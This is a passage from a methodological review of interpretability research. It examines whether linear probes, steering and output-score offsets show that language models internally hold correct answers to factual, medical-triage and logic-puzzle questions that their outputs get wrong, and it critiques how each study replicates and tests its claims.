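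A more basic problem is that the intervention used the same vector for every question. A direction that separates right answers from wrong ones doesn't specify which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The binding experiment, by contrast, pushed the model toward a particular word on each trial. The negative result is therefore weak evidence about whether a probe could read the answer to any one of these questions.

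The exact zero is also odd because Roy and colleagues report it even for runs in which the models sampled their answers instead of always choosing the most likely token. Sampling alone should turn a few wrong answers into right ones, so the steered models may no longer have been producing sensible answers. A count of the correct answers that steering made wrong would help check this, but they report only corrections.

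Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, used a task with only two answers, where a single direction has a better chance. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct 400 short patient cases, of which 144 described a hazard that needed urgent attention. A linear probe separated hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's own responses detected only 65 of the hazards and missed 79. The researchers then pushed the hidden state from the average for missed hazards toward the average for detected ones:

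| Push | Missed hazards corrected (of 79) | Detected hazards lost (of 65) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, strength 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Random vector, strength 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Random vector, strength 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Steering, strength 10 | 19 | 4 |

At strength 1, steering had no net effect and did no better than a random vector. At strength 10, it gained 15 cases but left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. The researchers did not run a random control at that strength because they ran out of computing time. These counts exclude the 216 benign cases that the model had classified correctly, where steering toward "hazard" could cause false alarms.

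The other methods did worse. Steerling-8B routes its computation through labelled medical concepts. Changing its hazard concepts corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but lost 25 of 47 detected ones. Changing random concepts corrected 26 and lost 29. Adjusting sparse autoencoder features in the Qwen model corrected no missed hazards and lost no detected ones.

Basu and colleagues compared the steering and random pushes at strength 1 with McNemar's test, which uses only the cases that one push corrects and the other doesn't. They considered every possible overlap between the two sets of corrections rather than counting the actual one. The counts to compare range from 5 and 7, if the pushes corrected entirely different cases, to 0 and 2, if the random push's seven corrections included all five of steering's. The p-value is at least 0.48 whatever the overlap, so the difference isn't significant.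 Still, both pushes ran on the same patients, and the actual overlap would have shown which cases responded only to steering.

Many of the 79 misses may not have been errors. The researchers classified the model's responses by keyword search, which overlooked advice such as contacting the patient's healthcare provider. A refined search raised the number of detected hazards from 65 to about 105. Basu and colleagues argue that the problem affects steered and unsteered responses equally, so it doesn't bias the comparison between them. But it matters for individual cases, because a "correction" might only be a change of wording in a response that was already adequate.

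## What studies of individual questions have found

Repair experiments usually apply a probe to each failure once before intervening. Two other studies put the same question to a model many times, and a third counts how many individual answers a correction fixes and how many it makes wrong. These studies provide more information about single errors than an average over failures does, but they mostly repeat the model's answers and use a single probe for all the readings.

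### A thousand answers to one question

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models store more facts than their answers reveal. They gave about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels to three models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model mark each as correct or wrong, and added the correct answer from the dataset if the model had never produced it.

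They then paired every correct answer $a$ with every wrong answer $\tilde a$. Given some score $S$ for answers to a question $q$, the model's knowledge of the answer is

$$K_q = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

Knowledge is external if the score $S$ uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal if $S$ uses its hidden states. The study tested three external scores: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked. The third did best in every setting.

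A probe on the hidden states beat even the external score for every model and every kind of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, so if the external score ranked half the pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second, ahead of all four wrong answers, so it ordered all eight pairs of right and wrong answers correctly. Ranking the answers by their probability of being generated ordered only three pairs correctly. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 samples, though "Volvo" did.

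On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For about one in six of these, or 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one once it was added to the candidates. (The figure is 7.2% if the model must also give the correct answer a probability below 0.01.) When all 1,000 samples are wrong, the chance of generating a correct answer is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. We can therefore be fairly confident that the model almost never produces the correct answer to a particular question in this group. The only evidence that its hidden states single out that answer is one probe's ranking.

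### How the probe learned to rank answers

Gekhman and colleagues trained one linear probe per model. The probe uses the hidden state after the model has processed a question and a candidate answer to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. They trained each probe on 2,000 questions that the model had answered correctly under greedy decoding. For each question, the training examples were the model's correct answer and a wrong answer sampled from the model at a high temperature, which makes the output more random.

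They chose this design because models mostly give right answers to questions they know and wrong answers to questions they don't. A probe trained on such answers might only learn to recognise which questions the model knows, which wouldn't help it rank several answers to the same question. They also removed training questions that overlapped with the test set.

Luck is an unlikely explanation for the 9%. The spouse questions had more than 200 distinct wrong answers each on average, so a random ranking would rarely put the correct answer first. It is harder to rule out that the probe partly learned to prefer names written in the dataset's style. The correct answers in the training data all matched the dataset's wording, and the answers that the researchers later added to the candidates came from the same dataset. One could check this by adding a different name to the candidates, one that correctly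 answers another question of the same kind, such as someone else's spouse, and counting how often the probe ranks it first. This would serve the same purpose as the query swap in the binding experiment.

### Many pairs, one reading

A question with one correct answer and 200 wrong ones has 200 pairs, but these are not independent replicates because the correct answer's score is in every pair. If the probe happens to overrate the correct answer, that answer will score higher in all 200 pairs.

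If the probe's scores were pure noise, $K_q$ over 200 independent comparisons would stay close to one half, with a standard deviation of about 0.035. If the same correct answer appeared in every pair, however, $K_q$ would be equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.29. The probe would then get at least 90% of the pairs right on about one question in ten.

A perfect ranking can also be fragile. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo" a probability of 0.080 and the wrong answer "BMW Group" 0.065. A slightly different probe could reverse the two, and the question would no longer count as perfectly known. The formal definition of knowledge averages over wordings of the question, but the study used only one because the experiment already required a lot of resources, so it also has no replicates across wordings.

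Most of this noise averages out over 1,700 questions, so the 40% gap is good evidence that, across many questions, these probes rank answers better than the models' output scores do. Part of the advantage may come from training, since the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions and the output scores on none. Using the probe to choose from the 1,000 samples raised accuracy modestly, from 21.2% under greedy decoding to 23.7%, while choosing the most probable sample gave 22.3%. When the correct answer was added to the candidates, the probe reached 32.0%.

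### Sorting errors by resampling

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, sorted errors into types by sampling 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The types are based on how many different answers appeared and how often the correct one did, and they cover 96% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's errors.

They then used the hidden states to test whether a probe could recognise a question's type from the model's greedy answer, and to measure how much accuracy would improve if a correctness probe were used to pick one of the 30 answers. The correctness probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, where they had found errors easiest to detect.

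| Type | The 30 answers | AUROC for recognising the type, four models | Gain when the probe picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | All correct | 0.81–0.88 (with the next type) | No room |
| Mostly correct | At least half correct | as above | Minimal |
| Consistently wrong, never correct | Same wrong answer in at least half | 0.59–0.67 (with the next type) | No room |
| Consistently wrong, sometimes correct | Same, with at least one correct answer | as above | Large |
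| Two competing answers | Correct and wrong about equally often | 0.61–0.68 | Large |
| Many answers, none correct | More than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 (with the next type) | No room |
| Many answers, some correct | Same, with at least one correct answer | as above | Large |

The large gains, which are for Mistral-7B-Instruct, reached 30 to 40 points in some cases. The paper's text attributes one of them to the type with many answers and none correct. By definition, that type has no correct answer to choose, so the intended type is presumably the one with some correct answers.

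An overall figure would combine all these rows. If the three types with large gains made up 20% of the questions and gained 35 points each, and the rest gained nothing, overall accuracy would rise by 7 points. We might mistake that for a slight improvement everywhere. The breakdown also rules out the explanation that the probe just favours the model's most common answer. On a consistently wrong question, the same wrong answer fills at least 15 of the 30 places, so such a probe would nearly always pick it.

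But each type is still a group of questions, and Orgad and colleagues use one probe that makes one choice per question. The probe reads 30 hidden states, each taken after a separately generated answer, so they aren't repeated measurements of a single failed run. Chance also affects which type a question falls into. If the model answers a question correctly 2% of the time, all 30 samples will be wrong with probability $0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$. More than half of such questions would therefore be classed as "never correct", although more samples would move them out of that type.

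### Two offsets for a thousand questions

A model's output scores can also contain the right answer when its final choice is wrong. Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, gave Qwen3.5 models logic puzzles with made-up words. For example, if Ivo is a marn, every marn is a pavo, every pavo is a joto, and every joto is bright, is Ivo bright? The possible answers are "true", "false" and "unknown", each correct for a third of the puzzles.

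Qwen3.5-9B gave "unknown" the highest score on 999 of 1,000 puzzles, so its accuracy was 0.333. A linear probe on the hidden state just before the answer was right on 0.830. To see whether the output scores held any of this information, the researchers added a constant $c_y$ to the score $s_y(x)$ of each label $y$ and took the new winner:

$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_y \,\big(s_y(x) + c_y\big)$$

Only the differences between the three offsets matter, so only two need to be chosen. These were chosen to make the three labels as close to equally common as possible on a separate set of puzzles, without using any correct answers. On one puzzle where the answer was "true", the scores were −3.49 for "unknown", −5.89 for "true" and −6.18 for "false". The offsets added 3.25 to "true" and 1.55 to "false", which raised "true" to −2.64, the highest of the three scores.

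They also tried three collections of reasoning problems in ordinary English, called ProofWriter, ANLI and FOLIO, and counted the answers that the offsets made right (gains) and those they made wrong (losses):

| Task and model | Accuracy before | Gains | Losses | Accuracy after | Gains as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen3.5-2B | 0.333 | 272 | 224 | 0.381 | 55% |
| Logic puzzles, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.333 | 371 | 102 | 0.602 | 78% |
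| ProofWriter, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.334 | 474 | 130 | 0.678 | 78% |
| ANLI, Qwen3.5-4B | 0.478 | 149 | 56 | 0.571 | 73% |
| FOLIO, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.348 | 437 | 146 | 0.638 | 75% |

The paper's headline result is that the offsets recover 9 to 34 accuracy points. That range excludes Qwen3.5-2B on the logic puzzles, where the offsets recovered 4.8 points, and Qwen3.5-9B on ANLI, where accuracy was already 0.638 and the offsets added nothing.

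Qwen3.5-9B had correct answers to lose because it nearly always said "unknown", which was the right answer to about 333 puzzles. The offsets made 102 of these answers wrong (31%) and corrected 371 of the other 667 (56%). Qwen3.5-2B's accuracy of exactly a third suggests that it also gave one label throughout. If so, the offsets made two-thirds of its correct answers wrong and corrected two-fifths of its wrong ones.

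### Shuffling the corrected answers

Any rule that spreads its answers over three labels will fix some errors of a model that always gives the same one. To allow for this, Yan and colleagues used a permutation test:

1. Take the corrected answers to all the questions in the test set.
2. Shuffle them among the questions, so that each label keeps its total count but the link between answer and question is lost.
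3. Record the accuracy, and repeat many times.
4. Compare the real accuracy with the shuffled ones.

When each label is correct for a third of the questions, shuffled answers are right a third of the time on average, however often each label appears among them. If the three labels were equally common after correction, shuffling would produce about 222 gains and 222 losses on the logic puzzles. A single gain is therefore weak evidence that the model's scores determined the answer to that question.

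On ProofWriter, 95% of the shuffles for Qwen3.5-9B had an accuracy between 0.304 and 0.363, far below the 0.677 reached without shuffling. Pythia-410M, an older and much smaller model, reached 0.353, which shuffling could plausibly produce (p = 0.10).

The paper reports p = 0.035 for Qwen3.5-2B on the logic puzzles. McNemar's test gives this value for 272 answers that became correct and 224 that became wrong, so it seems to be the p-value for the rise in accuracy, not for the permutation test. Qwen3.5-2B would probably pass the permutation test by a wider margin, since its 0.381 is over three standard deviations above the shuffled average, even though nearly as many answers became wrong as became correct.

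### Whether the reasoning was intact

Yan and colleagues conclude that many reasoning failures are "merely expression failures masking intact internal logic". Their evidence has a clear advantage over a probe's because their correction uses only two constants, which can't solve a logic puzzle, so any information in the corrected answers was already in the model's own scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha built a model by hand whose scores still distinguish the right answer although the same label always gets the top score, and Yan and colleagues' result is a real case of this.

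The permutation test doesn't support the rest of the conclusion, because it only rejects the hypothesis that the answers are unrelated to their questions. A model would reach 0.40 and pass easily if its scores settled one puzzle in ten and it guessed on the others. Qwen3.5-9B's 0.602 could mean that its scores settle about 40% of the puzzles and it guesses on the rest, or that each puzzle has a 60% chance of being answered correctly. The logic would be intact on some puzzles in the first case and perhaps on none in the second.

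The information may also come from something simpler than reasoning. The researchers removed every puzzle that a classifier could solve just from which words occur. Qwen3.5-9B's corrected accuracy on the remaining 645 was 0.594, almost the same as before, so such shortcuts explain little of the result. But accuracy fell to 0.515 on a version with inverted rules and to 0.467 on another stress test, and we would expect intact logic to cope better. The researchers say in their limitations section that passing the permutation test doesn't prove "human-like semantic processing".

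The corrected answer to a puzzle also depends on how common the researchers assume each label to be. They assume the labels are equally common, which is true of the test sets. If "unknown" were correct for 90% of puzzles, always answering "unknown" would be hard to beat, and the offsets would make many correct answers wrong. But moderate errors in the assumption did little harm, and Qwen3.5-9B still gained 24 points in the worst case the researchers tried.

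The study has something close to replicates. The researchers refitted the offsets on 30 different samples of 25 puzzles, and accuracy rose every time, to an average of 0.580 for Qwen3.5-9B. These refits change only the thresholds, not each puzzle's scores, so their results would agree too much to serve as independent replicates. The researchers also tried 20 variants of the prompt and answer labels, which would be more informative. Counting how many variants lead the model to the right answer on each puzzle would help to distinguish the 40% of settled puzzles from the same 60% chance on every puzzle.

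### Recall or truth

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that probes for correctness mostly detect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, whether or not what it recalls is true. For example, Barack Obama is strongly linked to Chicago in the training data. A model may use that link to say correctly that he worked there or wrongly that he was born there, and its hidden states could look much the same in both cases.

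To test this, they had LLaMA-3-8B complete 12,293 factual statements, and it got 3,506 right. They then blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, meaning it relied on a learned link to the subject. This gave 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

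For LLaMA, probes on the hidden state at the last token separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93, but from associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.69. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 0.92 and 0.63. Only 16% of LLaMA's errors are associated, so a probe with both LLaMA figures would have an AUROC of about 0.89 across all errors, which would mostly hide its weakness on associated ones. That weakness may matter more in ordinary use, because associated errors are concentrated on well-known subjects.

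Some of this difference is likely because of the way the errors are grouped. Cheang and colleagues classed errors as associated if they relied on the subject at least as much as a typical correct answer does, so these errors would be likely to look more like correct answers. But 0.69 is still above chance, so the hidden states may also carry some information about truth.

The objection applies most directly to error detection by Orgad and colleagues, whose work the paper names, and to other probes that compare answers to different questions. Orgad and colleagues' results fit the objection fairly well, because consistently wrong answers were among the hardest types to recognise, and these presumably often reflect a strong but mistaken association in the model.

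The objection about familiarity is weaker when a probe compares answers to the same question, as in Gekhman and colleagues' rankings and Orgad and colleagues' choice among 30 samples. All the candidates share one subject, so familiarity with the subject can't favour any of them. But a probe might still favour a candidate because of its link to the subject. For example, it might rank someone's spouse first because the two names often occur together, even if the hidden states contain nothing about marriage. In the Volvo example, both correct answers share a word with the question. One test would be to keep the subject and the candidates but ask about a different relation. A probe that reads the relation should then change its ranking.

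The objection doesn't apply to the logic puzzles, because a model can't have learned that Ivo is a marn, or to the binding experiment, because it draws new pairs for every trial. ANLI uses ordinary language about the real world, so recall could play a part there.

### What the studies repeated

| Study | Unit | Replicates | Claim earned | Claim not earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | A question and its candidate answers | 1,000 answers, one probe | Probes rank answers better than output scores do on average; on certain questions the model almost never gives the correct answer | A new probe would also rank the answer first on a given question |
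| Orgad and colleagues | A question and 30 answers | 30 answers, one choice by the probe | The probe's choice helps most on questions with mixed answers | The choice on a given question is reliable |
| Yan and colleagues | A question before and after correction | Refits and prompt variants, reported only as averages | Output scores contain information about the right answer that the top label hides | The reasoning on a given question was intact |
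| Cheang and colleagues | A completed statement | Five splits of the data, reported as averages | Probes detect associated errors much less well than unassociated ones | Hidden states contain nothing about truth |

Gekhman and colleagues found that a probe trained on 1,000 questions did almost as well as one trained on 2,000. They could therefore easily train one probe on each half of their training set and check how much the 9% of questions identified with each probe overlap.
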